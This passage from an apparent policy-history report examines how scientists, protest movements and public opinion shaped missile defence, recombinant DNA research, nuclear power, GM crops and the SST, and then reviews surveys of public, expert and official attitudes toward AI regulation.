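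The historian James Cameron, in *What History Can Teach* (2020), argues instead that President Nixon mainly wanted a missile defence as something to trade. Anger about the Vietnam War was turning into a revolt against military spending in general, and in August 1969 the Senate approved funding for the system by one vote. Nixon could see that the Soviets were building weapons quickly and that Congress was unlikely to fund many new American ones. By late 1970 he had made little progress on Vietnam or China, so the White House sped up the arms talks to get a success. Nixon used the strategists' arguments to win public support for the treaty, but privately shared many of his critics' doubts about it.

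Apart from any theory they had learned, the Soviets had a simpler reason to sign. American missile defences were technically ahead of theirs, and Cameron notes that limiting them was the Soviets' greatest concern in the talks. John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that the treaty succeeded because its supporters could use it for several purposes at once, including military advantage.

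Nixon's next decisions fit poorly with Adler's account. His administration pressed ahead with missiles that each carried several warheads, and with studies for new missiles and a new bomber. If the theory had been guiding policy, the administration should have held back other weapons that might make a first strike tempting. In 1985 Schelling complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because negotiators had ignored technology of this kind.

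Nixon's motives look mostly political, but the strategists mattered because they had a detailed proposal ready when he needed one. This is close to Kingdon's claim that specialists write the options while politics determines when anyone takes them up. Scientists from the network also helped cause Nixon's political trouble by testifying against missile defence in the Senate. Haas's test is hard to apply here because there is no second pair of superpowers without such a network to compare.

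### Scientists who paused their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

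About 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume gene-splicing research. They disagreed for most of the conference, but two things helped them agree. One was a plan to match the precautions to the estimated risk, using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The other was an evening session in which lawyers described how courts might hold them liable for an accident, and how outsiders might regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves. On the last day only a few voted against the final statement. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, issued similar guidelines that were stricter in places.

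The organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, which made agreement easier. In doing so they also exercised the kind of power Bachrach and Baratz described, because the conference never had to take a position on the questions that might have alarmed the public most.

The public got involved in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments. Some Harvard biologists opposed it, lost the argument inside the university and took their case to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. He held a televised hearing on the day the NIH guidelines came out. This fits Schattschneider's account of how the losing side in a dispute tries to draw in more people. The city council then stopped the riskier experiments for several months and appointed a review board of eight residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer.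 They heard many hours of testimony, and in January 1977 they unanimously recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards. The council passed an ordinance that applied the NIH rules to everyone in the city, whereas NIH had power only over research it paid for.

So a few scientists decided on a pause and roughly what should follow it, and a city government then delayed and slightly tightened the result. Congress considered several bills in 1977, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed. NIH began to relax its rules soon afterwards. Many biologists say it did so because the risks had turned out to be small. The historian Susan Wright gives more weight to pressure from researchers and the new biotechnology industry.

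The Asilomar pause, which people sometimes propose as a model for AI, was easier to arrange than a pause in AI development would be. In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the experiments, they mostly depended on public grants, and hardly anyone yet stood to lose a fortune by waiting. Companies that have borrowed billions for computing power would find it much harder to stop in response to a letter from colleagues.

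### Fallout and missiles in the suburbs

The public has also sometimes influenced nuclear weapons policy. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and one of the crew died. Tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions against testing. In the United States the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) campaigned from 1957, and researchers in St. Louis collected children's baby teeth to measure the radioactive strontium in them. In 1961 about 50,000 women marched or went on strike in dozens of cities. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

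Historians disagree about how much the protests contributed to the treaty. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the worldwide movement against nuclear weapons, gives them much of the credit. Cameron, following the historian Marc Trachtenberg, sees the treaty mainly as a settlement about Germany. A country that can't test in the atmosphere will struggle to develop a bomb, so the treaty helped keep West Germany from getting one. In return, the Soviets had reason to leave West Berlin alone. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also no longer wanted confrontation after the Cuban missile crisis.

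These explanations are compatible. Protest explains well why both governments wanted to be seen to end fallout, and the German question helps explain why they could agree in 1963. But protesters got much less than they had asked for. McNamara told the Senate that the treaty might even increase America's lead, because the United States was better at testing underground. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before. Public interest faded once the fallout was mostly gone, much as Wlezien's thermostat model would predict.

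Sentinel is a clearer case. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced this missile defence system, supposedly against China, and the Army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors near large cities. Scientists had privately advised presidents against missile defence for years, but their opposition had much more effect once the Army began choosing sites in the suburbs of Chicago, Boston and Seattle. Physicists from a laboratory near Chicago told residents that an interceptor might explode by accident, and in January 1969 more than a thousand people attended a meeting in Reading, outside Boston. Within days the new Nixon administration suspended the work. In March it replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, whose first sites were among missile silos in Montana and North Dakota.

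An activist minority of scientists and worried homeowners got the missiles moved, and historians generally credit them with turning an obscure programme into a national argument. National opinion can't explain the move, because polls in 1969 found that many Americans had no view on missile defence and that supporters outnumbered opponents. The activists did not end missile defence by themselves. The one-vote margin in the Senate was also due in large part to the Vietnam War, and the government still built one Safeguard site, which it closed within months of completion.

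The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s was far bigger. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Polls regularly found more than 70% of Americans in favour. In June 1982 up to a million people rallied in New York, and that November voters backed the freeze in eight of the nine states that held referendums on it. The House of Representatives passed a weakened resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one, and the freeze never took effect. President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984 against a candidate who had endorsed it.

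Much of the support was shallow. Many supporters told pollsters they would oppose a freeze if it left the Soviets ahead, and in 1984 most voters cared more about the economy. Even so, Cameron thinks the protests in America and Western Europe contributed to Reagan's turn towards talks with Soviet leaders, while he kept modernising the arsenal. Other historians put more weight on Reagan's own horror of nuclear war, or on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985.

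A few suburbs therefore got more of what they asked for than 70% of the country did. Sentinel needed specific sites and annual funding from Congress, so its opponents had several veto points (stages at which one actor can stop a project). Opponents of civil nuclear power had similar ones. Reagan, by contrast, could refuse a freeze without needing anyone's land. The suburbs were also asking for less, since many residents would have been satisfied if the missiles went somewhere else.

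### Cases that nobody writes about

A detailed history can disprove a simple theory. The hydrogen bomb decision, for example, refutes the claim that governments always do what their most senior scientists advise. But histories are a poor guide to how often something happens, because historians choose interesting, well-documented cases, which usually involve an open quarrel among important people.

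Missiles with several warheads probably changed the arms race more than Safeguard did, yet far fewer people have heard how the decision to develop them was made. Engineers and officials developed them in the 1960s with little public argument, and the Air Force and Navy were already testing them by the time senators began to object. Secrecy can hide a case completely. Soviet leaders secretly expanded their biological weapons programme after signing a treaty against such weapons in 1972. Outsiders learned how large it was only around the end of the Cold War, so a list of strategic decisions compiled in 1985 would have left it out.

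Research on expert networks has a similar problem. Cross points out that most studies look at a single case, and that one researcher deliberately chose an easy one, European policy on acid rain, where experts had many ways to reach officials. Suppose expert networks push for 100 policies and governments adopt ten. If researchers study only those ten, they will find experts behind every one and may conclude that experts usually win. Experts can also misread their own failures. Löblová (2018) observes in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making* that public health experts tend to blame bad communication when the reasons may be political.

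Researchers could avoid much of this by choosing cases before they know the outcomes, as Burstein did with bills in Congress. For weapons, they might take every new programme in one year's defence budget. For frontier AI, they might take every model that the large developers finished in a given year, including those released without controversy and those kept inside the company.

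## Nuclear power, modified crops and supersonic flight: what public opposition changed

Civil technologies give opponents more chances to organise than weapons do, because a government can design a warhead in secret but can't hide a power station from the people who live next to it. Since the 1960s, opponents have sometimes stopped a civil technology and sometimes changed almost nothing. The political scientist Felix Kolb notes in *Protest and Opportunities* that detailed studies of failed campaigns are very rare, so the failures deserve at least as much attention here as the successes.

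### Nuclear power in four political systems

In the 1970s France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany all had large nuclear programmes and movements against them. Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) explained the movements' different results by how easily outsiders could get a hearing and how well the state could carry out its policies.

| | State carries out its policies well | State struggles to |
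|---|---|---|
| Outsiders have many ways in | Sweden | United States |
| Outsiders have few ways in | France | West Germany |

Kitschelt expected movements to use hearings, lawsuits and elections where the political system was open, and confrontation where it was closed. They could delay reactors where the state was weak, even if official policy never changed. French opponents faced a closed system and a strong state. Sweden's system was open to critics and able to adopt a new policy. After a referendum in 1980, the Swedish parliament promised to close every reactor by 2010, but Sweden also let the industry finish 12 reactors, twice as many as were then running. Six of the 12 still run.

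Because each box holds only one country, any other difference between the four could explain the results equally well. Kitschelt considered whether governments protect nuclear power where they lack strong oil companies, but West Germany and Sweden also lacked them, and both retreated from nuclear power. Energy imports don't separate the countries neatly either. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* puts them at 58% of supply in Germany and 75% in France, both high, yet the two debates went very differently.

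### Wyhl and Malville

In early 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-western Germany. Police removed them, but several thousand came back within days and held the site for most of the year. In March a court withdrew the order that had let construction begin while lawsuits were pending, because it doubted that a delay would cause an electricity shortage. The state government and the company behind the project then agreed to a pause, and the company never built the reactor.

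Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* describes how demonstrators fought police at Brokdorf, near Hamburg, in 1976, and state branches of both federal governing parties began to turn against nuclear power. Courts had rejected every lawsuit while politicians agreed on nuclear power, but then their rulings became inconsistent. The judges in the Brokdorf case asked how they could identify the public interest when politicians could not. The government made new licences depend on a plan for nuclear waste, and officials issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982. The Brokdorf plant still opened in 1986.

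The French movement was older and at first larger. In July 1977 between 40,000 and 60,000 people marched on the site of an experimental reactor at Malville. The march ended in a violent clash with police, and the movement never fully recovered. Opponents sued over more than 14 planned plants between 1975 and 1981 and lost almost every time, partly because France had no atomic energy law with clear safety principles that courts could enforce. The main parties argued more about who should own the nuclear industry than about whether to have one. In 1981 a new Socialist government dropped one site, Plogoff in Brittany, where local resistance was fierce, but it reduced the national programme only slightly.

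German opponents had stopped most new construction, but closing the existing reactors took much longer. The Greens, a party that grew largely out of these protests, entered the federal government in 1998 and negotiated a gradual phase-out. Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed herself within days of the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, shortly before an important state election. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, 48 years after the occupation at Wyhl. France kept its reactors after Fukushima, which suggests that the accident alone does not explain Germany's decision.

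### Thirty thousand Austrians

Austria had finished its first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf, when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's government put it to a referendum in November 1978, expecting to win. Voters rejected it by 50.47% to 49.53%, or about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. The plant never ran, and a month later parliament banned nuclear power.

Kolb regards the result as a sort of accident, because public opinion had looked fairly favourable to nuclear power and the protest movement was only moderately strong. He thinks the opponents won only because most leaders of the conservative opposition argued for a no vote. Kreisky had also hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave supporters of nuclear power who disliked him a reason to vote no. He stayed, and his party won an absolute majority the next year. Voters had a real veto only because Kreisky had called the referendum.

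### Why Americans stopped ordering reactors

American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one they ordered between 1974 and 1978, when orders stopped. Cost is a better explanation than the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which people often blame but which happened in March 1979, after orders had stopped. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis than utilities had forecast, while interest rates and construction costs rose.

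Protest could have caused some of that cost, because lawsuits and stricter safety rules lengthen construction, and interest builds up while a plant is unfinished. Kolb cites a 1981 German estimate that, without court-ordered delays and changes in safety requirements, a kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity would have cost 6.1 pfennigs instead of 14.7. The difference of 8.6 pfennigs is an upper limit on the movement's effect, since engineers were also finding real faults and regulators would have tightened some rules anyway.

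Opponents who tried to stop American reactors directly mostly failed. Kitschelt noted in 1986 that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had ever permanently revoked a nuclear licence, although German courts later invalidated one. In 1976 Californians voted two to one against a measure to restrict nuclear power, and voters in six other states rejected similar measures.

The Three Mile Island accident had its clearest effect at Shoreham, on Long Island. After the accident, federal regulators required evacuation plans for the area around each nuclear plant, which gave local officials a way to block the plant that they did not have when construction began. The county and later the state refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the finished plant, which had cost more than $5 billion, never operated commercially.

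### Did opinion come first?

Kolb also compared 18 rich countries by the share of their planned reactors that had never run by 1986. The strength of the protest movement did not significantly predict this share. Splits among party leaders predicted it best, followed by public opinion. Movements also did much better in Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had not yet built any nuclear plants and had little to lose by abandoning nuclear power. Kitschelt's openness made a significant difference only after Kolb left out those four. Kolb's explanation is that once a government has spent billions, opponents can't persuade it to stop and need courts and other veto points to obstruct it.

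His measure counts a planned reactor as prevented even if its owner cancelled it for lack of money. This matters in cases like Britain, where most delays came from trouble inside the industry and the protest movement was very weak.

Public opinion may also be partly a result of these outcomes. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak compared surveys with how much of its 1974 nuclear plan each country had carried out by 1988. These are six of their eight countries, with opposition measured as the percentage against nuclear power minus the percentage in favour.

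| | Net opposition, 1978 | Net opposition, 1987 | Share of plan carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 12 | 6 | 132% |
| France | 2 | −3 | 103% |
| Germany | 11 | 19 | 72% |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 11% |
| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 0% |
| Italy | −24 | 46 | 0% |

In 1978 the Belgians and the French were more opposed to nuclear power than the Danes and the Italians, but Belgium and France built their reactors. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that public opinion shifted according to whether opponents succeeded. People who could not stop nuclear power came to see it as less of a problem, while people who had stopped it became surer that they were right.

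This fits France and Belgium well, but it is harder to apply to the other countries. Kolb reports that the Danish prime minister learned of strong public opposition from polls in 1976, before the first survey in the table, and shelved his nuclear plans. Those polls may have asked different questions, and Kitschelt mentions that both sides manipulated wording. In Italy, opinion swung after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and the government gave up its reactors after a referendum in November 1987. Still, if AI companies keep releasing models that most people dislike and opposition then fades, that might be more because people are resigned than because they are persuaded.

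### Modified crops in Europe and America

Genetically modified crops have had their genes altered, for example so that soybeans can survive a weedkiller. When the first American shipments reached Europe in 1996, hardly anyone on either continent knew much about them. In surveys over the next few years, only about a third of Europeans and fewer than half of Americans knew that ordinary tomatoes contain genes. Ignorance therefore can't explain why European governments stopped approving these crops while American farmers were planting them on about half their soybean fields by 2000.

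Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and a French small farmers' union led the European campaign against modified crops, and their timing was lucky. In March 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. The disease had nothing to do with modified crops, but it left people with very little trust in official assurances about food. George Gaskell and colleagues compared Europe and the United States in *Science* in 1999 and found that Americans trusted their food regulators much more than Europeans did.

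Shops changed their policies on modified food before most governments did. From 1996 two British supermarket chains sold a cheap, clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes, and it sold well. In 1998 the frozen food chain Iceland removed modified ingredients from its own products, and within about a year most of its large rivals did the same. The sociologist Rachel Schurman argues that supermarkets were the biotechnology industry's weak point, because a few chains sold most of the food and each was afraid of losing customers to the others. Ordinary soybeans were also available, so giving in cost the chains little. A few executives made these decisions, based on what they thought shoppers would do.

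New crops also needed the support of a large majority of European Union governments. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. After approving a crop in 1998, the EU did not approve another until 2004. A World Trade Organization panel later ruled that the delay had broken trade rules, but European farmers still grow very few modified crops. The opposition changed planting and food labels far more than it changed animal feed. Europe kept importing tens of millions of tonnes of soy a year, most of it modified, to feed animals whose meat needs no label.

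American regulators decided in 1992 that most modified foods needed no special label. In the early 2000s only about a quarter of Americans thought they had eaten any, although most processed food contained modified ingredients. Large majorities told pollsters they wanted labels, but Californians narrowly rejected a labelling law in 2012, after food and seed companies outspent its supporters about five to one. Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014, but Congress overrode it two years later with a weaker national rule.

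European opinion had some influence on American planting. In 2004 the seed company Monsanto shelved a genetically modified wheat because North American farmers feared losing buyers in Europe and Japan. A researcher who compared only American polls with American decisions would miss that reason.

It is hard to say how much of Europe's halt was due to the campaign, because the food scare, the protests, the supermarkets' decisions and the new governments in several countries all came within about three years. Without the scare, the European campaigners might have achieved no more than the American ones did.

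### The aircraft that Congress refused to pay for

In the 1960s the American government agreed to pay most of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner, the SST, partly because Britain and France were building one together. American Heritage described a plane that would carry 300 passengers at 1,800 miles per hour and produce a continuous sonic boom along the ground beneath it.

Suisman's *The Great Boomdoggle* describes how the opposition grew. At first it centered on one man, the Swedish aviation expert Bo Lundberg. From about 1966 the Harvard physicist William Shurcliff led it through a small citizens' league against the sonic boom, and in 1970 a coalition took its opposition to Congress. Friends of the Earth, then new, made the SST its first major target.

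Scientists and officials were divided. A panel chaired by the physicist Richard Garwin had privately advised President Nixon's White House to drop the programme, and Garwin later testified against it publicly. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974), quotes a defender of the plane who found the number of prominent scientists opposing it "downright frightening" and complained that some of them had also opposed the hydrogen bomb.

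In March 1971 the House voted narrowly to delete $134 million for two prototypes. Six days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *SST* (1971). The House had only just begun recording members' names in such votes, so members could no longer support the plane anonymously. Boeing laid off more than 5,000 workers, Time's *Half a Wing for the SST* reported. In May the plane's supporters briefly revived it in the House, but the Senate refused again.

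The SST would probably have lost money, and many members of Congress knew it. But Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which was also likely to lose money. *The Space Shuttle Decision* recounts that Washington was still willing to support aircraft companies that year, and in August the Senate approved loan guarantees for Lockheed by one vote.

Concorde also had organised opponents, but they had no similar opportunity to block it. The American plane needed Congress's approval every year, whereas neither Britain nor France could safely cancel Concorde alone. Their 1962 treaty had no withdrawal clause, and when British ministers wanted to cancel in 1964, they feared that France would take them to court. A privately funded training run is more like Concorde in that it doesn't need a legislature's approval every year to continue.

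The evidence on the SST is weakest on public opinion. The Press (1971), a New Zealand newspaper, wrote in an editorial a few days after the Senate vote that Americans were more aroused about the issue than British or French voters, but this was only the newspaper's impression. Without good polls over several years, we can't tell whether the coalition spoke for a majority or only persuaded Congress that it did.

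### Protest with and without a majority

Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, tried to measure the effect of protest. He counted the environmental, anti-nuclear and peace protests that the *New York Times* reported from 1975 to 1995, and compared each year's total with the next year's change in policy indicators, such as the environmental agency's share of federal spending or nuclear power's share of electricity. Protest alone did not predict any change the movements wanted, and it did not seem to shift public opinion either.

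Giugni found more effects when he multiplied the amount of protest by public support and by the number of sympathetic statements from politicians. Environmental spending tended to rise after years when all three were high, and nuclear power's share tended to fall after years when protest and public opposition were both high. No combination was followed by gains for the peace movement. He calls this a joint effect, meaning that protest works only when public opinion, political allies or both favour it at the same time.

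The statistical evidence is weak because each estimate uses 16 to 20 years of data and controls for no other factors. Of the 25 joint effects estimated, five were significant in the direction the movements wanted. Chance alone would produce about one, but several of the five are nearly the same test. I am most sceptical of the nuclear result, which is significant only at a lenient threshold.

Reactors take years to build, so protest could hardly change nuclear output a year later. American output fell after Three Mile Island, but partly because regulators kept reactors shut for safety work. Protest and public opposition also rose after the accident, so the accident could have produced the whole pattern.

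Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, reanalysed a larger dataset on the same three movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland. They divided the years into 30 periods of high or low protest and concluded that the joint effect largely held. The pattern is clear in their published figures if we count the public as favourable when more than half agreed with the movement.

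| Periods in which policy changed | Majority agreed | No majority |
|---|---|---|
| Much protest | 5 of 8 | 0 of 6 |
| Little protest | 1 of 4 | 5 of 12 |

Policy never changed after heavy protest that lacked majority support. When a majority wanted change, policy seems to have changed more often with protest (five in eight cases) than without it (one in four), though the difference could easily be due to chance. The five changes in the last box all concern military policy, which can change because a war ends, regardless of protest.

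Researchers disagree about how much protest adds. The sociologist Jon Agnone studied 406 environmental bills that Congress passed between 1960 and 1994 and found that protest did more for them than working inside the system, according to the University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004). Agnone counted laws while Giugni measured spending, and a law can pass with little funding.

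Kolb's data on 18 countries fit the joint effect less well. Public opposition and divided leaders predicted cancelled reactors better on their own than in combination with the strength of protest, so a fairly weak movement could win where conditions were good. He thinks movements mostly work indirectly, by first changing public opinion or dividing leaders. None of these studies has a source of variation as close to random as the rainfall that kept some Tea Party supporters at home, so they can't show whether protest caused the changes.

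### Five conditions that recur

Where opponents won, they usually had some of these advantages: visible local harm, an accident, a veto point, a substitute for the technology, and divided elites. Nobody has tested the whole list, and too few technologies have been studied well enough to test it properly.

The SST caused the most obvious local harm. In 1964 the US government tested public tolerance by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City. The flights caused more than 1,200 sonic booms in six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with the booms. But European shoppers turned against modified soybeans that had done them no visible harm, and French villagers failed to stop reactors they could see from their windows. AI data centres cause visible local problems, but a training run causes few that neighbours could distinguish from those of the building's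 ordinary work.

Chernobyl is the best test of what an accident does, because its radioactive cloud reached many countries within days. Koopmans and Duyvendak found that anti-nuclear protest surged in Germany, grew much less in Switzerland, barely changed in France and did not change in the Netherlands. In Kehl, on the German side of the Rhine, officials told children not to play on the grass, while French officials across the bridge said that lettuces very similar to Kehl's were harmless. German opponents were already running a large campaign against a nuclear reprocessing plant when the accident happened. The Dutch government, facing an election, quickly postponed its new reactors. This gave the Dutch movement what it wanted and left people little to protest against, so the number of protests is a poor measure of its success.

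After a project has been stopped, it is easy to look back and label whatever stopped it a veto point. Kolb avoided this problem by scoring each country's institutions against a fixed list that included federalism, referendums and strong courts. But he found a clear relationship only after removing the four countries that had never started building, which left 14.

The evidence that substitutes mattered is weaker. Supermarkets could buy ordinary soybeans and airlines could keep flying slower jets, so refusing the new technology cost them little. *Resources* suggests that the Netherlands could listen to critics of nuclear power because it had natural gas. But Denmark refused reactors even though it depended more on imported energy than any other country Koopmans and Duyvendak compared. Kolb found no relationship between energy imports and the fate of nuclear programmes.

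The explanation based on divided elites has the strongest statistical support, but Kolb had to judge how divided each country's parties were from histories of disputes whose outcomes were already known. The source of the divisions is also unclear. At Brokdorf, the party branches changed their positions after the demonstrations, so protest may have caused the split. In Austria, conservative leaders had a partisan reason to oppose Zwentendorf, because Kreisky wanted it. Opponents of a technology can use that kind of rivalry when it exists, but they can't count on it.

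## Surveys of the public, experts and officials on AI

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, while AI researchers are generally much more optimistic about it. But the two groups want similar regulation. We can test whose preferences influence policy only where the groups disagree, and surveys show fewer disagreements than the public debate about AI might suggest.

### What Americans want

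The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was developing too fast.

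CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Proposals for a ban usually concern superintelligence rather than all AI. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for such a ban, surveyed 2,000 American adults and reported that 64% thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until it is provably safe and controllable. That figure includes both people who would welcome superintelligence next year if it passed the right tests and people who would never accept it. It is decent evidence that most Americans don't want anyone to build superintelligence now, but weak evidence that they want a permanent ban.

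Most Americans think oversight of advanced AI is important, but they find it harder to say who should be in charge. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 how important it was that a "responsible entity" oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered 6 or higher, and 48% answered 10. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above".

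Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but the answer could also express distrust. That would fit the AP-NORC poll, in which 39% said they could trust neither party to handle AI well. A 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley University found that most Americans also had little or no trust in how businesses use AI. Among adults under 30, 47% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

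### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the most careful recent study of what people want from AI rules. They first asked whether AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average answer was 5.3, a little above "somewhat agree", with India lowest at 4.8 and China highest at 5.6.

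Each person then saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This design, called a conjoint experiment, measures how much each feature affects people's choices while the others vary. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chance of being chosen. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

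| | Safety rather than innovation | Government rather than firms | International rather than national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 3 | (0) |
| South Africa | 14 | (−3) | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | (3) | (2) | 5 |
| China | (1) | 10 | −4 |

These figures understate how often respondents chose safety over innovation when the two were paired, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, respondents chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time across all countries and about 65% in the United States. Americans clearly lean towards safety, but they still chose the innovation proposal in about a third of these pairs.

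Lundgren and Tallberg describe American policy as putting innovation first, relying on firms to regulate themselves, and acting nationally. Across the seven countries, this combination was the least popular of the eight possible. Their estimates imply that Americans would choose such a proposal about 40% of the time and one with the opposite features, which resembles the European Union's AI Act, about 60%. The description of American policy is rough, and it fits 2025 better than 2026, when federal officials reviewed some models before release.

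China's policy also differs from the seven-country average, since its government prefers national rules. But Chinese respondents prefer national rules too, strongly favour government control, and hardly distinguish between safety and innovation. China's policy therefore seems to match Chinese opinion better than American policy matches American opinion, although China has no competitive national elections. This match is little evidence of public influence, because the Chinese government may have shaped what people want, or respondents may have been careful about what they told a survey company.

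The study also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. A safety goal raised a proposal's chances by 8.5 points less among the elite group than among the others, while government control raised them by 8.6 points more. If this is right, well-off people care less about safety but are less willing to leave the rules to companies.

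However, the comparison pools all seven countries, and the elite group probably includes a disproportionate number of people from India and China. About 48% of Indian respondents and 35% of Chinese respondents were in the high-income band, compared with 13% of Americans. Indian and Chinese respondents of all incomes cared less about safety, and Chinese respondents especially liked government control, so some of the gap between elites and others may be due to differences between countries. Like Gilens's affluent Americans, most people in the elite group also play little or no part in decisions about frontier AI.

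### AI researchers

The Pew Research Center asked the public and AI experts the same questions in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts living in the United States between August and October 2024. Pew found the experts through lists of authors and speakers at AI conferences.

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
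| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| More worried that regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 58% | 56% |
| Little or no confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence that the government will regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |

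The groups disagree about how AI will affect the country, but they differ little on whether regulation is likely to be too weak. A stricter law would therefore not show which group legislators had listened to.

The experts also disagreed with each other. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. About 60% of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. An official advised mostly by industry would therefore hear a more reassuring account than one advised by academics.

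Researchers and the public probably disagree more about the pace of AI development than about regulation. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Roughly 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. On another question, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

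Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find the source of such disagreements. They fell into two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to gain power and avoid being switched off. The respondents are therefore not a single expert network in Haas's sense.

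Researchers may have changed their minds since 2023, as models have become far more capable. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that some leaders of frontier developers have also called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. President Trump has resisted because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

The public and some company leaders are on the same side of this disagreement. If the government slows AI down, either group could plausibly claim credit. The companies' leaders could start fewer training runs without waiting for a law, but they presumably ask for government action because none of them wants to slow down alone.

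### Local officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials in American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022, and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, and went from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

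American public support for regulating AI also rose, from 57% in 2020 to 66% in 2022, according to a survey cited in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The questions put to local officials and to the public differ too much for a precise comparison, but there is no sign of a large gap between the two groups.

Only 30% of the officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 52% did not. Most (57%) also thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years, but some of their counties later had to decide on data centres. These answers are more than three years old, and local officials have no say over training runs or releases. Cabinet secretaries and chief executives seldom fill in questionnaires, so their actions are better evidence of what they want.

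### Different questions, different answers

Two polls taken less than two weeks apart in September 2026 gave very different impressions of how much Americans care about innovation. AP-NORC asked people to rate several goals for AI policy separately. Ortutay and Sanders report that about half called promoting innovation "extremely" or "very" important, and about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, asked which goal they prioritised most, and 12% chose innovation and 76% chose safety.

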